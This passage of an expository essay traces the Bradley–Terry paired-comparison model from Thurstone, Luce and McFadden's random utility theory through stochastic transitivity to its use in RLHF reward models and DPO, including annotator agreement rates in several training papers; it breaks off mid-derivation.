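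### Why total wins are enough

The only data in the likelihood are each item's total wins and the number of times judges compared each pair. A win over the best item adds the same factor to the numerator as a win over the worst. Opponents affect only the denominator, which the experimenter fixes by deciding who will compare what. Given that schedule, the estimates depend only on the win totals, which statisticians therefore call sufficient.

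If judges compare every pair equally often, ranking items by the Bradley–Terry model is the same as ranking them by total wins, or by the share of comparisons won (the Borda score). If item A is stronger than item B, A has a better chance than B against any third item and a better than even chance against B, so A has more expected wins. Since expected wins must equal actual wins, the item with more wins must be the stronger one. When the schedule is uneven, total wins can give a different order from the model, as they do for versions 1 and 3 in the taste test above.

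Needing only the win totals is convenient, but they don't record which items beat which. Hamilton and colleagues point out that if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results changes no item's total, and so doesn't change the estimates. Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved in 1963 that win totals are sufficient only if the model is Bradley–Terry.

The estimates also don't depend on who made each choice. Version 3 would get the same strength even if one taster supplied all its wins and another all its losses.

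### Two judges and a pork roast

Bradley and Terry did consider the judges, however. Their 1952 paper contains a small example that Bradley retold thirty years later. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs fed one of three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times, making fifteen choices.

| Diet | Judge 1: wins | Judge 1: strength | Judge 2: wins | Judge 2: strength | Pooled: wins | Pooled: strength |
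|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.53 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.30 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.17 | 10 | 0.33 |

For judge 1, diets 2 and 3 won equally often, so they have equal strengths. Diet 1 won one comparison in ten against them, so its strength is a ninth of theirs. The ratio is 1 to 9 to 9, and dividing each number by their sum, 19, gives the figures in the table.

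To find out whether the judges differ, one can compare three models of the thirty choices. In the first, every choice is a coin flip. In the second, the diets have different strengths, but these are the same for both judges, which makes it a single-utility model. In the third, each judge has a separate set of strengths. Each model includes the previous one as a special case, so the maximum likelihood cannot fall from one model to the next, and the test is whether it rises by more than chance would explain.

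The log-likelihood is −20.794 for coin flips, −20.256 for shared strengths and −16.006 for separate strengths. The test statistic for each step is twice the increase in log-likelihood. Each step adds three strengths that must add up to 1, so only two of them are free to vary, and the analyst uses the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

| Comparison | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom |
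|---|---|---|
| Do the diets differ, if the judges share one set of strengths? | 1.08 | 2 |
| Do the judges differ from each other? | 8.50 | 2 |
| Total | 9.58 | 4 |

If the diets tasted alike, a value of 1.08 or more would occur by chance about 58% of the time, so the pooled data are no evidence that diet matters. If the judges shared one set of strengths, a value of 8.50 or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time. Diet seems to have affected the taste, but differently for the two judges, and pooling their results nearly erased the effect.

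The total of 9.58, which just passes the usual 5% threshold, adds up the evidence from each judge without requiring them to prefer the same diets. Bradley presumably had this in mind in 1953 when he recommended the method partly because it could combine the results of several judges who ranked the items differently.

Thirty choices is a small sample, for which the chi-square distribution is only an approximation. It is also somewhat unclear what the judges' disagreement consists of. Tested against random guessing, judge 1's choices alone give a chi-square of 7.36, and chance would produce a value at least that high about one time in forty. Judge 2's give only 2.22, which chance would equal or exceed about one time in three. Judge 2 may have liked diet 1 best, or may have been unable to tell the diets apart and guessed. Either would make the judges differ, so the test can't be used to tell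 which happened.

Bradley and Terry's first paper on the model included a test for disagreement between judges and an example in which it mattered. The test let them check whether a dissenting judge was only varying randomly around the panel's shared values, rather than assume so. Bradley later described the same test for groups of judges, such as demographic groups, or for tastings under different conditions.

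However, the test requires a record of who made each choice. Without the judges' names, the pork data consist only of 8, 12 and 10 wins, which cannot be split by judge. Similarly, an analyst can compare older and younger tasters only if their ages were recorded, and will miss a division based on a characteristic that nobody recorded.

Pooled data can fit the Bradley–Terry formula well even when the judges disagree. Bradley describes a way to check the fit, and the taste test of four versions passes comfortably, but this doesn't show that the judges had the same tastes. If two judges have exactly opposite tastes, their choices cancel out, just as opposite prejudices would in Thurstone's measure of tolerance. Every pair then comes out at 50%, which fits the formula perfectly with all strengths equal.

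Researchers did not always keep a record of which judge gave each answer. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, reanalysed a well-known 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five typewriter ribbons. Each secretary judged all ten pairs, so the usual assumption of independent answers was doubtful. Agresti had a method that allowed for the dependence, but each secretary's separate ratings were no longer available, so he had to demonstrate it on new data from 53 graduate students in Florida who compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi. Ignoring the dependence does not bias the estimated strengths in a large sample, provided that the model holds for the pooled answers, but it makes the stated margins of error wrong.

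### Luce's choice axiom

So far the formula covers only choices between two things. In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended it to menus of any length. He began with a condition on the choices themselves and didn't mention hidden impressions.

Suppose that a customer offered coffee, tea or milk picks coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%. The customer picks one of the two hot drinks 80% of the time, and coffee makes up 50/80 of those occasions, or 62.5%. Luce's choice axiom says that if the café runs out of milk, the customer will pick coffee over tea 62.5% of the time. In symbols, if B is a smaller menu taken from a larger menu A, and a is an item on both,

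P(a from A) = P(a from B) · P(something in B from A).

In this example, 50% = 62.5% × 80%. Equivalently, the odds of choosing coffee over tea are 5 to 3 whether or not milk is available. People often call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Luce proved that if no choice between two items is ever certain, the axiom holds exactly when each item has a strength π such that

P(a from A) = π_a / (sum of the strengths of everything in A).

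The proof defines each item's strength as its share of choices from the full menu. The axiom then implies that an item's share of choices from any smaller menu is its strength divided by the total strength of the items on that menu. For a menu of two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Luce's result let analysts justify the formula by testing whether people's choices obey the axiom, without having to assume a particular curve for impressions that nobody can observe. In 1977 Luce described the axiom as "a canon of probabilistic rationality" and likened it to the economist Kenneth Arrow's principle that adding an option a person wouldn't choose should not change what the person does choose. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues made the connection exact in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2021). They dropped the requirement that every option have some chance of being chosen,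 and proved that the axiom then describes someone who first narrows the menu to the options that are best by a fixed preference, and then picks among those at random in a consistent way.

That describes one rational person, as the title of Luce's book suggests. A group of such people need not obey the axiom, as the standard objection to Luce shows.

### Debreu's near-duplicates

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in a 1960 review of the book. In his example, a listener choosing between recordings of Debussy's string quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony picks the Debussy 60% of the time. The listener also picks the Debussy 60% of the time over a second recording of the Beethoven, by the same orchestra under another conductor, and is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings.

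The strengths are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 2, so when all three options are available, Luce's formula gives the Debussy a probability of 3/7, or 43%. It therefore predicts that a listener who preferred Debussy to Beethoven will choose Beethoven more often than Debussy once a second copy of the symphony is available. It would be more natural for the Debussy to stay near 60% and for the two Beethovens to share the rest.

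The second Beethoven recording competes with the first far more than with the Debussy, so it isn't irrelevant to the choice between those two. Under Luce's formula, any new option takes choices from all the others in proportion to their strengths, which is plausible for coffee, tea and milk but not for two recordings that the listener can barely tell apart.

A group can break Luce's axiom badly even when each of its members obeys it exactly. For example, imagine the one listener is replaced by a hundred, of whom sixty love Debussy and forty love Beethoven. For each Debussy lover, the Debussy recording has a strength of 99 and the two Beethoven recordings have a strength of 1 each. For each Beethoven lover, the Debussy has a strength of 1 and the Beethovens 99 each. The group picks the Debussy over the first Beethoven 59.8% of the time, and still picks it 59.0% of the time when all three recordings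 are available. But adding the second Beethoven raises the group's odds of picking the Debussy rather than the first Beethoven from about 1.5 to 1 to about 2.9 to 1.

A violation of the axiom doesn't show that a group is divided, because a single listener can also produce one, as in Debreu's example. Somebody who is in a Debussy mood on 60% of evenings and a Beethoven mood on the rest would produce the same figures as the hundred people. The axiom fails in both cases because the values of the two Beethoven recordings rise and fall together, across evenings or across people.

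### Which noise gives Luce's model?

Luce knew that his axiom and Thurstone's theory of hidden impressions gave almost the same predictions for pairs, and he asked what distribution the impressions would need for the two theories to agree exactly. The psychologists Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that the double-exponential distribution, called the Gumbel in the first section, makes them agree for menus of any length.

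The derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose that each item's impression is independent of the others and that the probability of item i's impression falling below x is

exp(−π_i · e^(−x)).

The probability that every impression on the menu falls below x is the product of these terms. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is exp(−S · e^(−x)), where S is the sum of the strengths. The largest impression therefore follows the same kind of curve as a single one, with strength S.

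Item i wins at level x if its impression is x and all the others are lower. The probability density for that is π_i · e^(−x) · exp(−S · e^(−x)). The density for the largest impression being x, whichever item it belongs to, is the same expression with S in place of π_i. Item i's share of this density is therefore π_i / S at every level, so its overall probability of winning is also π_i / S, which is Luce's formula.

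Hamilton and colleagues credit W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh with a psychological account that would explain this distribution. In 1967, the two proposed that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, it follows a bell curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, it follows a Gumbel curve for many common kinds of stimulus, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

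Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, asked whether the Gumbel is the only noise distribution that makes Thurstone's model give the same choice probabilities as Luce's. It isn't when the choice is between two items. That choice depends on the noise terms only through their difference, which has to follow a logistic distribution, and more than one noise distribution produces a logistic difference.

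The simplest example is the Gumbel distribution's mirror image, which has its long tail on the other side. Flipping both noise terms reverses the sign of their difference, but this doesn't change the paired-comparison probabilities because the logistic distribution is symmetrical. Take three items with strengths of 2, 1 and 1. Under either kind of noise, the first item beats each of the others 67% of the time, and the other two split their comparisons evenly. No number of paired comparisons could show which kind of noise is present. But if people choose from all three at once, the first item gets 50% of the choices with Gumbel noise and 53.3% with the mirror image.

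Yellott proved that this holds generally. Once the data include choices from three items as well as from pairs, only the Gumbel distribution gives Luce's model. A choice from three involves two differences at once, and these share a noise term. How the two differences vary together contains information about the shape of the noise that a single difference lacks. (The bell curve is an exception to the ambiguity. No other distribution reproduces all of its predictions, even for pairs.)

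He also found a condition that would have led Thurstone to the Gumbel, had Thurstone thought of it. If somebody chooses from one coffee, one tea and one milk, and then from ten identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent noise of the same shape for every item, only the Gumbel guarantees this. The chance stays the same because every drink gains the same number of copies. Debreu's objection still applies if only the coffee is multiplied by ten. If the three drinks were equally popular before, Luce's formula then raises coffee's share from 33% to 83%.

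Changing the shape of the noise doesn't answer that objection. Replacing the Gumbel with a bell curve only raises the Debussy's share of the three-way choice from 43% to about 44%. The problem comes from assuming independence, which Thurstone had not originally done. His correlation r lets two impressions move together, and a high r between the two Beethovens keeps the Debussy near 60%. Yellott's theorem also assumes independence, so three-way choices can reveal the shape of the noise only if the items' values don't rise and fall together, as they generally do in a group whose members like different things.

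## What does the random term stand for?

Luce's formula reached economics around 1960, and economists gradually gave its random term a new meaning. Thurstone had used the term for fluctuations in a person's impressions. Luce left out the impressions and treated the choice itself as probabilistic. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for the two economists' Nobel Prize, describes Thurstone and Luce as treating individual choice as "intrinsically probabilistic". Daniel McFadden assumed instead that people know what they want and that only the analyst is uncertain.

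### Commuters who know what they want

McFadden wanted to predict who would drive to work and who would take the bus or train. In his model, a person's utility for an option has two parts, u = v + e. The first, v, is the same for everyone with the same recorded characteristics who faces the same fares and journey times. The second, e, is particular to the individual. One commuter may like reading on the train, and another of the same age and income may hate crowds. The Royal Swedish Academy stresses that both parts are deterministic. The randomness comes from the analyst picking a commuter at random from the population without knowing that commuter's e.

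If the values of e for the different options are independent across the population and follow the Gumbel distribution, the share of people choosing each option follows Luce's formula. Suppose v for the train exceeds v for the bus by 0.85, so that 70% of commuters take the train. In Thurstone's account, a typical commuter would waver between the two. In McFadden's account, the other 30% have personal reasons for taking the bus that outweigh the 0.85 difference, so they will take it again tomorrow.

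*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) pointed out that the two accounts are "formally equivalent". A single subject who draws a new utility function before each choice, and then picks the best option, produces the same probabilities as people drawn from "a population with differing, but fixed, utility functions" who each choose once. This appealed to McFadden because the second account fits economists' usual assumption that consumers are rational. It is also Thurstone's Case II in reverse, since McFadden applied a formula for one person's repeated answers to many people.

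This was a new way for economists to think about variation. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, McFadden (2000) recalled that before the 1960s they usually treated a whole market as one representative person. When the data departed from the theory, they put the difference into an error term and blamed bad measurement rather than "unobserved factors within or across individual agents". According to *Probabilising the consumer*, several economists of the 1950s had modelled the individual consumer as probabilistic, which was closer to the psychologists' approach.

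McFadden soon tested his model on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new electric railway under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed commuters before BART opened. As he recounted in Access Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, while his model predicted 6.3%. In 1975 the figure was 6.2%. McFadden admitted that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

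Even without those errors, the forecast couldn't have shown which account of the random term was correct, because BART would carry 6.2% of trips whether the same 6.2% of commuters rode it every day or every commuter rode it about one day in sixteen.

### What the analyst doesn't know

Unrecorded differences in taste are only one of the four sources of randomness that Manski (1977) distinguished in *The structure of random utility models*. The others are unrecorded characteristics of the options, measurement errors, and the use of proxies in place of the variables that matter. A commuter might avoid a bus because they dislike buses, because it is always full, because it takes longer than the timetable suggests, or because they have little money despite a good income. An analyst without this information would put all four reasons into the same random term.

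None of these reasons requires the commuter to be inconsistent. Three of them don't involve differences in taste either, so a commuter who departs from the model's prediction every day may have the same tastes as everyone else but a worse bus service.

The random term can also contain mistakes. McFadden conceded in Access Magazine that people are less consistent in pursuing their interests than simple economic theories suggest, and he attributed most of this to mistakes in perception. For example, people respond more to parking charges than to the depreciation of their cars. Such mistakes can be as persistent as tastes, since someone who overlooks depreciation today will probably overlook it again tomorrow.

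| Reading | What varies | If the same person chooses again |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstone | The person's impressions of the options | The answer may change |
| Luce | The choice itself | The answer may change |
| Differences of taste | Which person the analyst happens to draw | The answer stays the same |
| The analyst's ignorance | Anything missing from the data | It depends on what is missing |

The readings can all be partly true at once. *Dissecting the random component of utility* treats differences between people as only one component of the variation an analyst can't explain. It also reviews evidence that the size of the random term probably varies between people, and even within one person. Because the random term sets the unit of the scores, a group with a larger random term will show a smaller gap between train and bus even if it values the train just as much.

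### Every random utility model is a mixture of rankings

McFadden's equivalence is an instance of a more general result. For a finite list of items, ignoring ties, every random utility model gives the same choice probabilities as some population of people with fixed rankings, and vice versa.

The proof starts from any random utility model, which draws one utility for each item. These utilities rank the items, so the model gives each possible ranking a probability. The item chosen from a menu is the one ranked highest, so the chance of choosing A is the total probability of all the rankings that put A above everything else on the menu.

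We can also go the other way, from a population of rankings to random utilities. Suppose we draw a person at random and give their favourite item a utility of 3, their second a 2 and their third a 1 (starting from a higher number if the list is longer). The utilities are then random variables, and the item with the highest utility is always the one the person would choose. Any other numbers would work if they preserved the order.

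Because of this result, economists often skip the utilities. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon), for example, defines a random utility model as a probability distribution over strict rankings.

The Bradley–Terry model is one of these models. In 1960, the economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician H. D. Block brought Thurstone's and Luce's work into economics. They proved that for any set of choices that follows Luce's formula, some random utility model reproduces it. A matching population is easy to construct for three items.

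Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. We can find the share of people with a given ranking by applying Luce's formula twice, first to choose the top item from all three and then to choose the second item from the remaining two. A comes first with probability 3/6, and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the ranking ABC has a share of 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

| Ranking | Calculation | Share | People out of 60 |
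|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 20 |
| ACB | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 10 |
| BAC | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 | 15 |
| BCA | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 | 5 |
| CAB | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 | 6 |
| CBA | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 | 4 |

When these 60 people compare A with B, 36 of them (60%) choose A: the 20 who rank the items ABC, the 10 who rank them ACB and the 6 who rank them CAB. Bradley–Terry also predicts 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. Similarly, 45 people (75%) choose A over C and 40 (67%) choose B over C, exactly as the model predicts. When all three items are available, 30 people choose A, 20 choose B and 10 choose C, a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1.

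All 60 people in this population would each repeat their answers if asked again, and the four with the ranking CBA would again disagree with the average order on every pair. Yet the Bradley–Terry model fits the population's choices perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the disagreement is noise.

The same percentages would come from 60 identical people who each drew a ranking at random before every choice, so they are not evidence against noise either. Economists call this second account random preference theory. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* uses a version in which each person has a set of preference orderings and draws one at random for each decision.

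### How many people hold the opposite view?

Even if the analyst knew that everyone had a fixed ranking, the comparisons wouldn't show how many people held each ranking. Here is a second population of 60 people that gives the same result as the first for every pair.

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 20 | 31 |
| ACB | 10 | 5 |
| BAC | 15 | 9 |
| BCA | 5 | 0 |
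| CAB | 6 | 0 |
| CBA | 4 | 15 |

In both populations, 36 people prefer A to B, 45 prefer A to C and 40 prefer B to C. But only 4 people in the first population rank the items CBA, the reverse of the average order, while 15 do in the second. McFadden noted that choice probabilities set only limits on the shares of the rankings. Here at most 15 people can hold the ranking CBA, because only 15 prefer C to A, and there could be none.

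Asking people to choose from all three items would distinguish these two populations, since 30 people choose A in the first and 36 in the second. With four items, even choices from every possible menu may not distinguish two populations. Suppose that everyone in both populations prefers hot drinks to cold ones. In the first, half the people rank the drinks coffee, tea, juice, water, and the other half rank them tea, coffee, water, juice. In the second, the coffee drinkers prefer water to juice and the tea drinkers prefer juice to water. For every menu, the same share of people choose each drink in both populations. People choose a cold drink only when no hot drink is available, and a record of that choice doesn't show which hot drink they prefer.

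### When majorities go in a circle

In some populations, disagreement does show in the comparisons. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the people prefer A to B (the first and third groups), two-thirds prefer B to C (the first and second), and two-thirds prefer C to A (the second and third). This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who found it while studying elections.

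No set of utilities can produce these majorities, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Each item wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one item and one-third with the other, so if every pair is compared equally often, all three have the same number of wins. Since the Bradley–Terry estimates then depend only on win totals, the model gives all three the same utility and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

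If a different 300 people judged each pair, the misfit would be obvious. The model would expect each item in a pair to be chosen 150 times, but the actual counts would be 200 and 100. The usual chi-square statistic would be 100 with one degree of freedom; if the model were correct, it would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. Nobody in the population is indifferent between any two items, and whichever item wins, two-thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative. An analyst who looked only at the estimated utilities would see three equal scores and might conclude that people had no preference.

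### How much consistency each model requires

A majority cycle is an extreme case. Researchers have defined several milder requirements, known as stochastic transitivity, for the results of comparing three items in pairs. Given two results that favour the first item, such as 60% for A over B and 80% for B over C, each requirement sets a minimum for A over C. The last row gives the minimum for a population with fixed rankings.

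| Requirement | A over C |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 86% exactly |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | More than 80% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | More than 60% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Any mixture of rankings | At least 40% |

Any model in which the probability depends only on the difference between two utilities satisfies the strong form, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, and so is larger than either.

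Real choices often break this rule. He and Natenzon collected three examples.

| Experiment | First over second | Second over third | First over third | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 85% | 50% | 67% | 85% |
| Lotteries | 95% | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Frog calls | 63% | 84% | 69% | 90% |

In the first, the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked the largest 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. The lottery choices came from 21 students at Caltech. In the frog experiment, female túngara frogs chose between recorded male calls.

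The question of which rectangle is larger has a correct answer, so differences in what the inmates valued don't plausibly explain the 67%. The judgment was harder when the shapes differed. A violation of strong transitivity is therefore evidence against the simple formula, but not evidence that people have different values.

He and Natenzon keep one utility per item and divide the difference between two utilities by a distance d, which is larger for items that are harder to compare:

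P(i chosen over j) = F((u_i − u_j) / d(i, j)).

They proved that a set of paired choices fits this formula exactly when it satisfies moderate transitivity. Thurstone's full law is a special case, in which d is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. Case V and Bradley–Terry assume that every pair has the same d, so they cannot describe the rectangles. The more flexible formula still rules out majority cycles, because the item with the higher utility must win more than half the time.

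### The triangle condition

A mixture of rankings can produce a majority cycle, but it can't produce every possible set of percentages. Consider the three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". Nobody with a ranking can agree with all three, and nobody can disagree with all three. Each person therefore agrees with one or two of them, and the average over any population must satisfy

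1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle condition. The three two-thirds majorities in the Condorcet paradox add up to 2, which is the upper limit. If each majority were 70%, they would add up to 2.1, and no population of people who each rank the options could produce them.

Rearranging the condition gives the last row of the earlier table. P(A over C) must be at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, which is 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4. The condition is more lenient than weak transitivity here, but it can be much stricter when majorities are large. If A beats B and B beats C 95% of the time, weak transitivity is satisfied even if A beats C just 51% of the time, while a mixture of rankings requires at least 90%. This is because 5% of people dissent on each pair, so at least 90% agree with both majorities and must prefer A to C.

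McFadden and Marcel Richter extended the argument to any number of items. If choices come from a mixture of rankings, then for any list of choices, repeats allowed, the probabilities can't add up to more than the largest number of those choices that one person with a fixed ranking could make. Conversely, if every list meets this condition, some mixture of rankings fits the data. With more than a few items, though, there are far too many lists to check. Checking the triangle conditions alone isn't enough, because a counterexample by He and Natenzon with six items satisfies all of those conditions, and moderate transitivity as well, but can't be produced by any mixture of rankings.

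### Can one person's preferences go in a circle?

So far the cycles have come from groups. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky tried to produce them in individuals, using five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning.

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| a | $5.00 | 7/24 |
| b | $4.75 | 8/24 |
| c | $4.50 | 9/24 |
| d | $4.25 | 10/24 |
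| e | $4.00 | 11/24 |

The prizes were written in figures, but the chances appeared only as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbours by the size of the prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But he expected them to choose e over a, because the difference in the chances would be too large to miss. He tried this on 18 Harvard students, selected eight whose answers looked promising, and had each of the eight judge every pair 20 times. Most of them showed the pattern he predicted, and he concluded that their preferences were intransitive.

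With only 20 answers, someone with no preference between two gambles would still choose a particular one at least 12 times about a quarter of the time. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one of the eight students departed significantly from weak transitivity.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that weak transitivity was the wrong thing to test, because someone whose ranking changes but is always transitive can violate it. They re-examined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with mixtures of transitive rankings.

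A mixture of transitive rankings can produce even the cyclic pattern that Tversky predicted. Suppose that before each choice a student draws one of five rankings with equal probability: abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc or eabcd. The cycle consists of a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a. Each of these preferences appears in four of the five rankings, so the student would choose in line with it 80% of the time, or in about 16 choices out of 20. The majority choices would therefore form a cycle, although the student's preferences were transitive at every choice.

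Tversky's account, in which people ignore small differences in the chances and notice large ones, still explains the same majorities more simply than the mixture does. The mixture includes students with the ranking deabc, who would like the two safest gambles best, followed by the riskiest, and it is hard to see why anyone would. But Regenwetter and colleagues needed only to show that the choices didn't prove intransitivity, and any set of transitive rankings is enough for that.

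Tversky calculated each student's percentages from that student's choices alone, so any mixture must describe changes within one person. If a hundred students had each judged every pair once, the same 80% majorities could have come from five groups of twenty who never changed their minds.

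## How did the model come to train AI systems, and what happens to dissenting labels?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to increase that number. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so researchers ask people to compare examples and use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a reward. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

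### From a choice to a reward

Once an annotator has chosen between two responses, the reward model, a neural network, takes in the prompt with each response in turn and outputs a score r. Developers then adjust the network to reduce its loss on that choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Here σ is the logistic function, which the first section called F. (Thurstone used σ for a dispersion.) The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the annotator's choice. Minimising the total loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, the method Zermelo used to rate chess players.

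Suppose the network scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, nearly three times as strongly. When 70% of annotators pick A, the two effects balance at a gap of 0.85, as they did for the three groups in the first section.

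Zermelo's method gave each player a separate number. A reward model calculates a score from the text, so it can score responses that nobody has compared. However, its only inputs are the prompt and the response, with nothing to identify the annotator, so a response gets one score even if half the annotators love it and half hate it.

Developers then train the AI system to produce responses that score highly, usually subtracting a penalty if the system differs too much from its starting version. They do this partly because the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on.

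### Four papers and their words for disagreement

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this procedure work with modern neural networks. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip was better. After 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons they made themselves. Annotators could call two clips equal, which counted as half a choice for each, or say they couldn't compare them, and the researchers then dropped the pair.

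Under the Bradley–Terry formula, wrong answers become extremely rare as the gap in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that people slip at a constant rate however obvious the answer is, so they assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random:

P = 0.9 · σ(gap) + 0.05.

This probability never falls below 5% or rises above 95%. If one annotator in twenty sincerely disagreed with the rest on every pair, the formula could treat all of that disagreement as slips. If 70% choose A, the estimated gap rises from 0.85 to 0.96, because some of the votes for B now count as random answers. The assumption was reasonable for most of these tasks, which had a true reward to check against. The main text gives no agreement rate, but it lists "inconsistency between different contractors" as one possible reason why human feedback sometimes did worse on Atari games than feedback generated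 from the true score.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then applied the method to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), training a model to summarise Reddit posts. They defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired annotators because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. They therefore measured an annotator's "accuracy" by how often that person agreed with a researcher.

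On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but a researcher's choice is hard to treat as the right answer when another researcher would reject it more than a quarter of the time. Stiennon and colleagues attributed "substantial noise" to the comparisons being "quite difficult and subjective". Difficulty and subjectivity are different problems, because people may miss the right answer to a difficult question, whereas a subjective question may not have one. In its instructions, the team told annotators to consider accuracy, clarity and several other qualities, but warned that there were no firm rules for trading one off against another.

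They also found that a majority vote of three annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. Either random mistakes averaging out or stable differences in preference could explain this gain. If every annotator and researcher independently gets the right answer 83% of the time, any two of them will agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three will agree with a researcher 78% of the time, very close to the observed 77%. The arithmetic is identical if nobody makes mistakes and, in each pair of summaries, 83% of people firmly prefer one and 17% firmly prefer the other.

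Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any written request, producing OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time. The loss splits each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses supplies 36 comparisons from one person. The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

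Ouyang and colleagues called these rates "quite high", but later acknowledged that annotators "disagree with each other on many examples". They doubted that the average annotator's preference was always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. They couldn't easily have found the contested examples in their own data, because most comparisons had been labelled by just one annotator each.

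For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected crowdworkers for writing quality and did not filter them by agreement, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

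| Paper | Agreement between | Rate | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | – | None in the main text | "inconsistency" |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators and researchers | 77% | "high" |
| | Two researchers | 73% | "substantial noise" |
| | Two annotators | 72% | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training annotators | 72.6% | "quite high" |
| | Two new annotators | 77.3% | "quite high" |
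| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | "poor" |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and annotators differed. Even within the summarisation project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. A "quite high" rate of 73% still means two annotators disagree on more than a quarter of pairs.

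Bai and colleagues also found that the reward model's scores predicted the crowdworkers' choices very well for helpfulness. As with the earlier models, though, a good fit to pooled choices doesn't show whether individual crowdworkers wavered or consistently disagreed with one another.

### Training without a separate reward model

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the AI system on the comparisons directly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of such methods, give the derivation, which starts from the aim of ordinary RLHF: high reward with a penalty for drifting. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained system gives response y, π_ref(y) for the starting version's probability, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible system then satisfies

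π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

Both responses to a prompt have the same Z, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

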